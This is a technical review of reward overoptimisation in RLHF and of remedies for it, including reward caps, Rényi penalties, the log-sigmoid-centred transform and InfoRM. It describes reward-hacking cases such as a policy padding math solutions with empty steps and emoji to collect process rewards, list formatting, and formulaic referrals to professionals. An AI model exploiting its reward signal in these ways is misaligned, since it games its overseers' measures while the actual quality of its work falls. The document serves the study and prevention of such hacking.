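Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacks on language models. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored only 2.24 and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the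 time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points. They tested only two models and a tiny part of the space of possible texts, but found no sign that catastrophic Goodhart caused the reward hacking seen so far.

Capping each response's reward removes the failure in any case. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average of a reward with range B can rise by at most B · √(KL/2). When B = 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 limits the gain to about 0.012. The cap has to apply to individual responses. Kwa and colleagues point out that if one bounds the average instead, by maximising σ(average of U) minus a KL penalty, a few extreme responses can still lift the average to its limit while barely increasing the penalty.

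One can also keep the reward and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which charges more for large increases in the probability of rare responses:

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_y π₀(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]^α

This divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. With α = 2, it is 11.5 and 18.4 for the two policies in the numerical example, so it now rises as the high scores become rarer and more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the reward finite under heavy tails. They tested the penalty on rewards with artificially heavy tails and on adversarial token sequences. In both cases, the proxy reward matched the gold reward more closely than under a KL penalty.

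Bounding does not remove errors inside the permitted range. Light-tailed errors can also cause overoptimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed arose because the error depended on quality. They give an example in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is zero except for middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, where it is large but averages zero. Almost all of the highest scores then belong to middling responses. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of these highest-scoring responses tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, the top of the middling range, but their argument still holds because selecting for ever higher scores brings no further improvement.

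A cap can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would leave it no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses that are beyond the limits. Preferences between chatbot answers probably have fewer such extremes, so the risk is smaller there.

### Rankings that a cap cannot correct

An increasing transformation preserves the reward model's ranking, so the optimal policy never gives an overrated bad response lower odds relative to a good one than the SFT model did. At best, those odds stay the same, as they do with the ceiling of 2 in the earlier example.

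For best-of-n sampling with a single reward model, a strictly increasing transformation of the reward changes nothing, because the same response still scores highest. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are. A hard ceiling does create ties, and breaking them at random gives good responses at the ceiling a chance of being selected over an exploit.

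Correcting the ranking requires information beyond the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses reward hacking in best-of-n by penalising responses whose reward estimate is uncertain. An unusual response with a high score can then fall behind a familiar one with a slightly lower score.

A transformation can also lower the reward again at high scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests such a reward on instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained only on passing these checks, the share of constraints it satisfied rose from 22% to 41%, but a separate response-quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16. The paper's remedy adds a bonus for responses whose log-likelihood under a reference model lies within a set band. This is stricter than a ceiling because responses above the band lose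 the bonus.

With both limits in place, the quality score was 4.01. Without the upper limit it was 3.51, and with a bonus that simply grew with log-likelihood it fell to 1.91, with responses more than three times their original length. The upper limit clearly improved quality but made the model much worse at satisfying the constraints. With both limits, it satisfied only 29% of them. A band on the reward model's own score would add another difficulty, because one would have to know at what score good responses end and exploits begin.

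### Saturation and slow learning

Once most responses score above a ceiling, the policy can no longer learn which of them are better. Razin and colleagues analyse this effect using reward variance, which is how much the reward varies over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses, so it measures how well the reward separates the responses the policy is likely to give.

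The reward's variance affects learning speed through the policy gradient. The average of ∇log π is zero, so the gradient of the expected reward is the covariance between the reward and ∇log π. This covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the reward hardly varies, the gradient must therefore be small, even if the reward ranks every response correctly.

Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient cannot recover quickly, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. For exact gradients and very small steps, they prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

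(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over training prompts at the start. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to any reward by which one might measure progress, including the true one.

For example, if two equally likely responses have centred scores of 0 and 1, their sigmoid-shaped rewards have a variance of 0.013. If both scores rise by four points, the variance falls to 0.00003, about 400 times less. Capping the scores at 3 instead of applying the sigmoid would reduce the variance to zero.

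In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. They compared five learned reward models, the true reward, and a squeezed version of the true reward that kept responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. All rewards were on the same overall scale. The squeezed reward had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the true reward and 0.314 to 0.630 for the learned models.

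Training on the squeezed reward, which ranked every pair correctly, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the five learned rewards and the squeezed one, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Six rewards are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the result for the squeezed reward is good evidence that an order-preserving transformation can slow learning by itself.

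The advantage of high variance did not always last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. A cap is partly meant to slow learning, to discourage the policy from pursuing scores that mean little. Slow learning becomes a problem when the cap is so low that real improvements lie above it.

The choice of algorithm also matters, because GRPO partly undoes smooth saturation. Two responses with centred scores of 4 and 5 have sigmoid rewards of 0.982 and 0.993. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. A hard ceiling below 4 makes the two rewards equal, so normalisation cannot recover the difference.

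### Rewards that add up over steps

Limiting each reward does not limit the total when the policy can collect many rewards. This happens with process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of the finished answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematical problems. The policy received a reward for a correct final answer and a process reward of at most 1 for each step.

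The policy learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote lines such as "Understand pattern", with a reward of 0.98, and "Find known numbers", with a reward of 0.97. Later steps were single words or emoji. The solution's total reward was 146.42.

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two changes. Their Clip method replaces the process reward rₖ of step k with

min(rₖ − η, 0)

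for a chosen threshold η. A step that scores above η earns nothing, and a worse one costs something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The Delta method gives each step the difference rₖ − rₖ₊₁ between its process reward and the next one. The second-to-last step keeps its full reward, and the last step receives no process reward, only the reward for the answer. When one adds these up, the intermediate terms cancel and only r₁ remains. From any later step k onwards, the sum is likewise rₖ, whatever the policy writes afterwards.

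They evaluated the trained models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with the model choosing its most probable token at each step:

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| With raw process rewards, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| With normalised process rewards, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| With normalised process rewards, after five epochs | 12.36% |
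| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The caps prevented the collapse, while normalisation only delayed it. The benefit over rewarding correct answers alone is much less certain. The best combination gained 0.86 points, but with 5,000 test problems each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Stronger models had little room to improve, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went from 83.30% to 83.38%. Its accuracy with random sampling rose from 52.76% to 81.22%, but Gao, Xu and colleagues note that the initial model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, so much of this gain may come from fixing that.

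The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports a related solution in which a step's value is the minimum of the future rewards instead of their sum. Adding steps therefore cannot raise the value, and the solution substantially reduced the hacking of process rewards.

Even a bound on the total may not be enough, at least outside language models. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents in a small grid world where they had to get through a locked door and also earned rewards for relieving needs that built up over time. The relief rewards cancel over an episode in much the same way as in Delta, so their total has a fixed limit, and solving the task earned more than that limit in all the layouts tested. Yet when the agents had an easy action that reset their needs, they solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In further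 runs with a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, they solved the task every time.

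## The log-sigmoid transform and diminishing returns

Most designers of caps and curves begin with the shape they want. Wang and colleagues began with a statement of what training should achieve and derived the shape from it. Their log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transform, presented at the ICML conference in 2024, replaces the proxy reward with

u(x, y) = log σ(z), where z = r(x, y) − r_ref(x)

Well below the reference this curve is almost a straight line with slope 1, and well above it the curve is almost flat.

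### Deriving the transform

Suppose that every response to a prompt is either good or not, and that P(good | x, y) is the chance that a person would call response y good. Wang and colleagues want the policy to produce the responses that the SFT model would produce if one kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

A response with an 80% chance of being good thus doubles its odds relative to one with a 40% chance. To control how far the policy moves, Wang and colleagues raise the second factor to the power 1/β, which gives the target

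π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The tilting formula gives the optimal policy for a reward u as π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), up to normalisation. The two expressions match if u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

This probabilistic view of the KL penalty appears earlier in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which derives the usual objective by conditioning the starting model on an event called optimality. The probability of that event depends on the raw reward. Wang and colleagues instead define the event first and derive the reward from it.

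P(good) has to come from a reward model. If labellers had marked single responses as good or bad, a classifier trained on those marks would output the log-odds of "good", and the reward would be log σ(r). But comparisons only give the log-odds that one response is preferred to another. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. This definition includes the centring, because under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of that preference is σ(z), where z is the response's reward minus the reference response's reward. The transformed reward is then log σ(z).

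### How the incentive changes

In Wang and colleagues' example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the raw score makes the better one ten times more likely relative to the other at β = 1. The transform multiplies that ratio by only 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. Lower on the scale the two rewards differ much less:

| Chance of beating the reference | Factor under the raw score | Factor under the transform |
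|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 10.1 | 10 |
| From 10% to 50% | 9 | 5 |
| From 50% to 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 10.1 | 1.01 |

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the chance that the reference would still win, so the incentive to improve a response shrinks as that chance falls. The slope is 0.95 at z = −3, 0.5 at the reference (z = 0) and 0.05 at z = 3. An ordinary sigmoid has a slope of only 0.045 at z = −3, so a policy trained on it gets little signal from its worst responses. The log-sigmoid keeps that signal but has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still produce a very large negative reward and disturb the critic's training.

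The missing lower limit also means that the earlier bound of exp(B/β) on the growth of a response's probability does not apply. A different bound holds if the reference is the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores. At least 15% of SFT responses then have a P(good) of 0.5 or more, so the normalising sum is at least 0.15 · 2^(−1/β), and no response can become more than 2^(1/β)/0.15 times as likely as it was under the SFT model. This limit is about 13 at β = 1 and 6,800 at β = 0.1.

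### What the derivation takes for granted

With β = 1 the policy changes fairly little, because even a perfect response can only double its odds relative to one at the reference level. Wang and colleagues used much smaller values, from about 0.02 to 0.14 in the helpfulness runs, which set a far stricter standard than a single favourable judgement. When 1/β is a whole number k, P(good)^k is the chance that k people, judging independently, would all prefer the response to the reference. The target is then the SFT distribution conditioned on all k favourable judgements. The helpfulness settings correspond to a k between about 7 and 49.

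The definition also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the model fails when preferences run in a circle, because different qualities decide different comparisons, and when labellers disagree with one another. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A reward model trained equally on the three pairs gives A, B and C the same score. With B as the reference, the transform then uses a 50% probability that people prefer A, although the true figure is 70%.

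*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) deals with labels that depend on a hidden context, such as who the labeller was. For such labels, a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, restated in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), shows that if the compared pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of winning against all the alternatives. The log-sigmoid transform instead needs the chance of winning against one particular reference.

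Even where the model fits, the scores must be on the right scale. If a reward model's scores are twice as far apart as they should be, a response that people prefer to the reference 80% of the time appears to win 94% of the time. The slope of the curve at that response falls from 0.2 to 0.06, so the policy stops improving such responses too early. With the raw reward, the same error would only have the effect of halving β.

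*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models' probabilities match actual frequencies on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. A model that ranks responses well may therefore still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of responses, whereas training pushes a policy toward responses that its own reward model overrates.

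In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with models and data very similar to those of Wang and colleagues. Their smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters, picked the preferred response in 66.7% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Part of that error comes from the labels, since human raters often agree less than 77% of the time on such data. But reward models that were equally accurate on held-out data disagreed more and more about the policy's outputs as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty.

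These findings support Wang and colleagues' practical argument for flattening the curve, that a reward model can hardly distinguish 99% from 99.9%. But that argument is hard to reconcile with their derivation, which assumes that σ(z) is the true probability. The transform is exactly right for the stated goal if this assumption is true. Otherwise the derivation fails, although the flat part of the curve still limits how much the policy gains from errors among high scores. However, an exploit with z = 12 still counts as almost certainly good, so the policy has a strong incentive to move to it from a response below the reference.

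In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) sample 100 SFT responses per prompt and compute q, the share of them that a new response outscores. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves q unchanged, so q depends on the order of the scores and not on their offset or scale. With log q as the reward, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ · q^(1/β). Best-of-n sampling produces a distribution proportional to π₀ · q^(n−1), so setting β = 0.1 gives the same distribution as best-of-11.

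Balashankar and colleagues call ordinary reward models miscalibrated because their scores do not track q, and the mismatch varies from prompt to prompt. This complaint differs from that of Thies and colleagues, since a model could predict every comparison correctly and still have scores that are not ranks. Balashankar and colleagues used q itself as the reward and got higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than several competing methods at the same KL divergence. Those methods did not include the log-sigmoid transform.

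### Setting the reference

Wang and colleagues use the 85th percentile of the SFT scores as the reference for helpfulness and the score of a canned refusal for harmlessness. These references also have to lie where the reward model's scores are still reliable. If a reference is too low, the curve flattens while the policy still has much to learn. If it is too high, all responses lie on the straight part of the curve, where log σ(z) is nearly equal to z, and the transform has almost no effect.

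Both mistakes show up in the earlier example of a prompt with an ordinary answer (90% of SFT responses, score 0), a good answer (9.99%, score 2) and an exploit (0.01%, score 12). At β = 0.1 the raw score gives the exploit practically all of the probability. With the transform, the result depends on the reference:

| Reference score | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 89.5% | 10.5% | 0.01% |
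| 0 (85th percentile) | 3.0% | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 (95th percentile) | 0.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With the lowest reference, the policy hardly differs from the SFT model. With the highest, the good answer has only a 50% chance of counting as good, and the exploit's probability relative to the good answer's rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, enough to offset its rarity. The 85th percentile works well here partly because of the KL penalty. At β = 0.02, about the weakest penalty in Wang and colleagues' helpfulness runs, the exploit's share in the middle row would rise to 36%.

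### Results with a single reward

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which contain 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons between possible replies in a dialogue. They used half of each dataset to train the reward model and the other half to train the policy. The reward models were fine-tuned from T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, and the policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. They trained the policy with PPO at eight KL strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, and compared raw and transformed rewards at equal distances from the SFT model. The transformed reward needed a smaller β to reach the same distance, because once a response scores above the reference, improving it further adds little reward.

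Two models served as evaluators. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A helpful response counted as a win if its T5-XXL score was above the 85th percentile of the SFT responses, and a harmless one if its score was above the 95th. The second evaluator was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which chose the better of a policy response and a random SFT response. Each pair was presented eight times in each order, and the majority choice won. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate at every KL divergence under both evaluators.

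Eisenstein and colleagues, who used a similar T5-XXL judge, warned that its errors might correlate with those of smaller models trained on the same data. In the helpfulness test, the judge's threshold is also the percentile used as the reference in training, which favours a method designed to get responses past that level. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 judge used no percentile. Still, no people judged the responses, and the transform did not prevent reward hacking in a later comparison by Fu and colleagues.

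The scores changed as expected from the shape of the curve. At about the same KL divergence, the policy trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in very high scores as less reward hacking and the drop in very low scores as less underfitting, meaning fewer prompts on which training brought no improvement. They also found that, under the raw reward, high scores from the smaller T5-base model were much higher than those from T5-XXL. The transform narrowed this gap most for the highest scores.

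Wang and colleagues then looked for two shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists. On harmlessness, the policy's answers to different questions became more alike as it moved away from the SFT model, and many of them advised the user to consult a professional. They found this advice by sorting the outputs into topics, and measured how common it was by searching for words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Both shortcuts became much less common with the transform.

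A word search cannot show whether a referral to a doctor was appropriate, so these counts are only a rough measure of hacking. The reduction is still interesting because Eisenstein and colleagues had found that combining five reward models did not stop policies from overusing formulaic answers, since all five shared the same bias. The transform does not remove a bias towards lists either, but once a response scores well above the reference, turning it into a list adds almost no reward.

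These gains depend on centring. Without it, the log-sigmoid made the policy less helpful than no transformation did, probably because its slope then varies with each prompt's arbitrary reward offset. The slope is 0.98 for prompts where the SFT model scores around −4, but 0.018 where it scores around 4.

The offset can also be reduced during reward model training. To make scores from different reward models comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. A log-sigmoid without a reference might do less harm after such training, although zero would then mark the midpoint of a training pair's scores, not the score of a response that is good enough.

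### Combining several rewards

Developers often want a response to be both helpful and harmless, and they usually add the two reward models' scores, with or without weights. A very high score on one property can then make up for a poor score on the other. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards instead:

u(x, y) = log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂)

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. If the two judgements are independent, exp(u) is therefore the probability that the response is good in both respects, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

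Suppose one response beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The first response has odds of 9 on both properties, and the second has odds of 0.82 and 99. The product of the odds is 81 for each response, so their raw scores have the same total and training on those scores favours neither. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the transform favours the first, more balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and nearly 400 at β = 0.1.

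The independence assumption requires only that the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness be independent for a given response to a given prompt. The two properties may well still be correlated across responses. The assumption fails if, for example, a general liking for a response influences both judgements.

How much the independence assumption matters depends on the probabilities. If both are 90%, the chance that a response is good on both counts must lie between 80% and 90%, so the product, 81%, is off by at most 9 percentage points. If both are 50%, that chance can be anything from 0% to 50%, so the product, 25%, can be off by as much as 25 points. The error also grows with the number of reward models. If five models all measure the same trait and each gives 80%, the product is 33% when the true figure is 80%, so training would push the policy far too hard toward that trait.

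The sum has no weights, so the references set the balance between the two properties. A lower reference for one property makes its reward flatten sooner, so more of the training signal comes from the other. For best-of-k (also called best-of-n) sampling, Wang and colleagues used each property's median SFT score as its reference. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They note that these choices are probably not optimal.

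The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response won if T5-XXL scored it above the SFT median on both properties. The transformed sum did better with both PPO and best-of-k, for k up to 191. The best-of-k result isolates the effect of the AND rule, because an increasing transformation of a single reward would not change which response is selected. With PPO, the advantage appeared even close to the SFT model, where there is little reward hacking, and became very large further away. The policies trained on the transformed sum also had more balanced scores on the two properties.

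The win criterion is itself an AND, so it favours a method built to satisfy one. Developers may not always want an AND, however. Balashankar and colleagues point out that the transform heavily penalises poor performance on any single property. This suits harmlessness, but it may be too strict for a property such as creativity that not every response needs. The transformed sum has remained in use, and *CSPF* (2026), which presents another way of combining reward models, includes it as a baseline.

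A related curve suggests that the penalty for poor responses matters more than the flattening at the top when rewards are combined. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the idea of diminishing returns from economics. With the settings that worked best in their experiments, a score r becomes

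log(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise

This curve flattens much more slowly than the log-sigmoid and has no upper limit. Gemma 2B was trained on Anthropic's data with the sum of the transformed harmlessness reward and the raw helpfulness reward. With a larger Gemma model as judge, the resulting policy won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties, against a policy trained on the sum of the two raw rewards.

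Replacing the logarithm with a straight line made the policy only slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. Removing the double penalty below zero did much more damage. The policy began to evade questions, and its helpfulness dropped sharply. The zero threshold applied to uncentred scores, so it may have marked different levels of quality on different prompts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also did not test the log-sigmoid itself, whose much flatter top could have a larger effect.

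## Filtering the reward model through an information bottleneck

Capping or reshaping the score cannot correct a wrong ranking, so the reward model itself has to change. Miao and colleagues propose InfoRM, in which the reward model compresses each response into a short, noisy list of numbers and computes the score from that list alone. They intend the compression to keep what matters to people and discard shortcuts such as length. Whether it discards a shortcut depends on how well that shortcut predicts the labels.

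### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose a labeller has compared two responses, and each is equally likely to have won. The uncertainty about the result is then one bit. If the longer response wins 70% of such comparisons, knowing which one is longer lowers the uncertainty to 0.88 bits, so length carries about 0.12 bits about the result. A feature that picks the winner 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that picks it half the time carries none. The general formula is

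I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The result is zero only if A and B are independent. Mutual information therefore also registers relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. If labellers dislike very short and very long answers equally, length may be uncorrelated with quality and still carry information about it.

Human preferences are hard to predict, so 0.12 bits is a lot. In the InfoRM experiments, the standard reward model picked the preferred response 73.6% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Choices that accurate carry only about 0.17 bits of information about the labels.

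### The objective

Let X stand for a prompt with two responses, Y for the label that marks the preferred one, and S for the compressed representation. InfoRM maximises

I(S; Y) − β_IB · I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information the representation carries about the label. The second is the information it carries about the input once the label is known, and β_IB sets how heavily the objective penalizes that extra information.

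Miao and colleagues write this coefficient, β_IB, as β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. β_IB applies while the reward model learns from comparisons, and the KL coefficient applies later, during reinforcement learning. Raising β_IB makes the reward model discard more information. InfoRM did best with a β_IB of 0.1, and the strongest baseline with a KL penalty used a β of 0.001. These values are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't tell us which constraint is tighter.

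Nobody can compute either term exactly for a large language model, so InfoRM optimises a lower bound on the objective. Since the reward model computes S from X without seeing the label, the information splits neatly:

I(X; S) = I(S; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

For example, if S records only which response is longer, it holds one bit of information about the input, of which 0.12 bits concern the label and 0.88 do not. Miao and colleagues replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), which is larger but easier to bound. This makes little difference, since the new objective with a coefficient of 0.1 has the same optimum as the original with a coefficient of 0.111.

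### The encoder and the loss

A language model reads the prompt and one response, and a linear layer converts its last hidden state into 256 numbers. Half of these are means, written μ, and the other half are standard deviations, written τ. The representation is a random draw from the resulting Gaussian distribution with 128 dimensions:

s = μ(x, y) + τ(x, y) · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each dimension. A small network g then computes the reward, r = g(s). The space of these representations is the reward model's latent space.

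The noise is essential because a single number of unlimited precision could encode an entire response in its decimals. Noise obscures small differences, so to preserve a distinction between responses, the encoder has to move their means apart or reduce the noise, and the loss penalises both. The reparameterisation trick writes the draw as a fixed formula in μ, τ and ε, so gradient descent can adjust μ and τ despite the randomness.

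For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) + β_IB · (KL_w + KL_l)

The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for each response lies from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension:

KL = ½ · Σ (μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²)

where the sum runs over the 128 dimensions. This KL divergence has nothing to do with the policy. Averaged over the data, it can only overstate the information that the representation holds about the input, so minimising it also limits that information.

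A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response incurs no penalty, but it carries no information. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the loss when β_IB is 0.1. That is a large increase compared with the gain from a simple feature like length. Random guessing gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69, and if the longer response wins 70% of the time, predicting from length alone lowers it to 0.61. The reward model therefore has to use its latent space sparingly.

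The published formula for the reward still contains ε, so taken literally, it would give the same response a slightly different score each time. An implementation can avoid this by using the mean μ to score the policy's responses.

### Spurious features that predict the label

The bottleneck discards information that does not help predict the label. But a spurious feature can still help predict the label, because what labellers chose is not always what people want. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to InfoRM. It argues that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because nothing in the objective refers to the biased feature.

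In the length example, suppose length is the only feature available and the longer response wins 70% of comparisons. Recording which response is longer takes one bit. At a β_IB of 0.1, that bit lowers the objective by 0.1, but the 0.12 bits it provides about the label raise the objective by 0.12, for a net gain. A noisy record can provide more information about the label for each bit about length, up to (2 · 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 bits. Dropping length entirely is therefore optimal only if β_IB exceeds 0.16.

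Raising the coefficient that far would not target length specifically. In the exact solution of the bottleneck problem, an input's representation depends only on the label probabilities given that input. If the first response has a 70% chance of winning in two pairs, in one because it is longer and in the other because it is more accurate, the ideal encoder represents both pairs the same way. Stronger compression makes the prediction less precise, but it does not change how much length and accuracy contributed to it.

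This argument assumes unlimited data and an encoder that can compute anything. With a limited number of comparisons, the bottleneck can help in two ways. It can discourage the reward model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. It can also select among the many reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, because the penalty favours those that retain less information about the response. If length predicts the labels only because longer answers contain more relevant detail, a reward model that already represents the detail gains nothing from also representing length, so the penalty favours leaving length out. If labellers prefer length for its own sake, or if length is easier to learn than detail, the penalty offers no such protection.

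Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem on generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training sample and its loss on new data. Their bound is proportional to the square root of log I(X; S) / n, where n is the sample size. The logarithm is probably a mistake, because it is negative when I(X; S) is below one, which leaves the square root undefined. Bounds of this type normally contain I(X; S) itself. Either form of the theorem concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model has rarely seen.

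### Simulated runs with wrong labels

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The policy was Pythia-1.4B, and a reward model based on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, supplied the gold reward. The proxy reward models were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. All training data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preferences. The SFT model generated two responses to each of 20,000 instructions, the gold reward model labelled the better one, and the proxies were trained on these labels. Another 20,000 instructions served as prompts for PPO. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, Miao and colleagues also reversed 25% of the labels in a second version of the data.

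With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and the reversed labels made the fall worse. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising whether or not the labels were reversed. Adding the bottleneck improved the final gold reward more than enlarging a standard reward model did, though InfoRM also improved with size. When the prompts for PPO came from Flan, a different collection of instructions, the policy trained on the standard reward model deteriorated significantly, while InfoRM's results stayed fairly stable.

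A KL penalty helped the standard reward model up to a coefficient of 0.001. Stronger penalties made training steadier but lowered the final gold reward. InfoRM did better than the standard reward model at every setting.

Miao and colleagues' test favours a bottleneck because they chose which labels to reverse at random. Nothing in the responses predicts which labels are wrong, so a reward model can fit them only by memorising individual pairs. The reversals also make a given β_IB stricter. If the longer response originally wins 70% of comparisons, it wins only 60% after a quarter of the labels are reversed. A noisy record of length then yields at most 0.04 bits about the label per bit kept about length, down from 0.16, so at a β_IB of 0.1 it is no longer worth keeping. A feature that originally picked the winner 90% of the time still picks it 70% of the time and remains worth keeping.

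The simulation does not show whether InfoRM removes shortcuts that human labellers favour. The gold reward model may itself score long answers higher. If it does, a proxy that learns the same bias is correct by the simulation's standard, and the gold reward will not fall when the policy exploits that bias.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

A more direct check is how often the reward model picks the better of two existing responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, an extended version of the InfoRM paper, trained standard and InfoRM reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, starting from four open language models. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the standard reward model first and InfoRM second:

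| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

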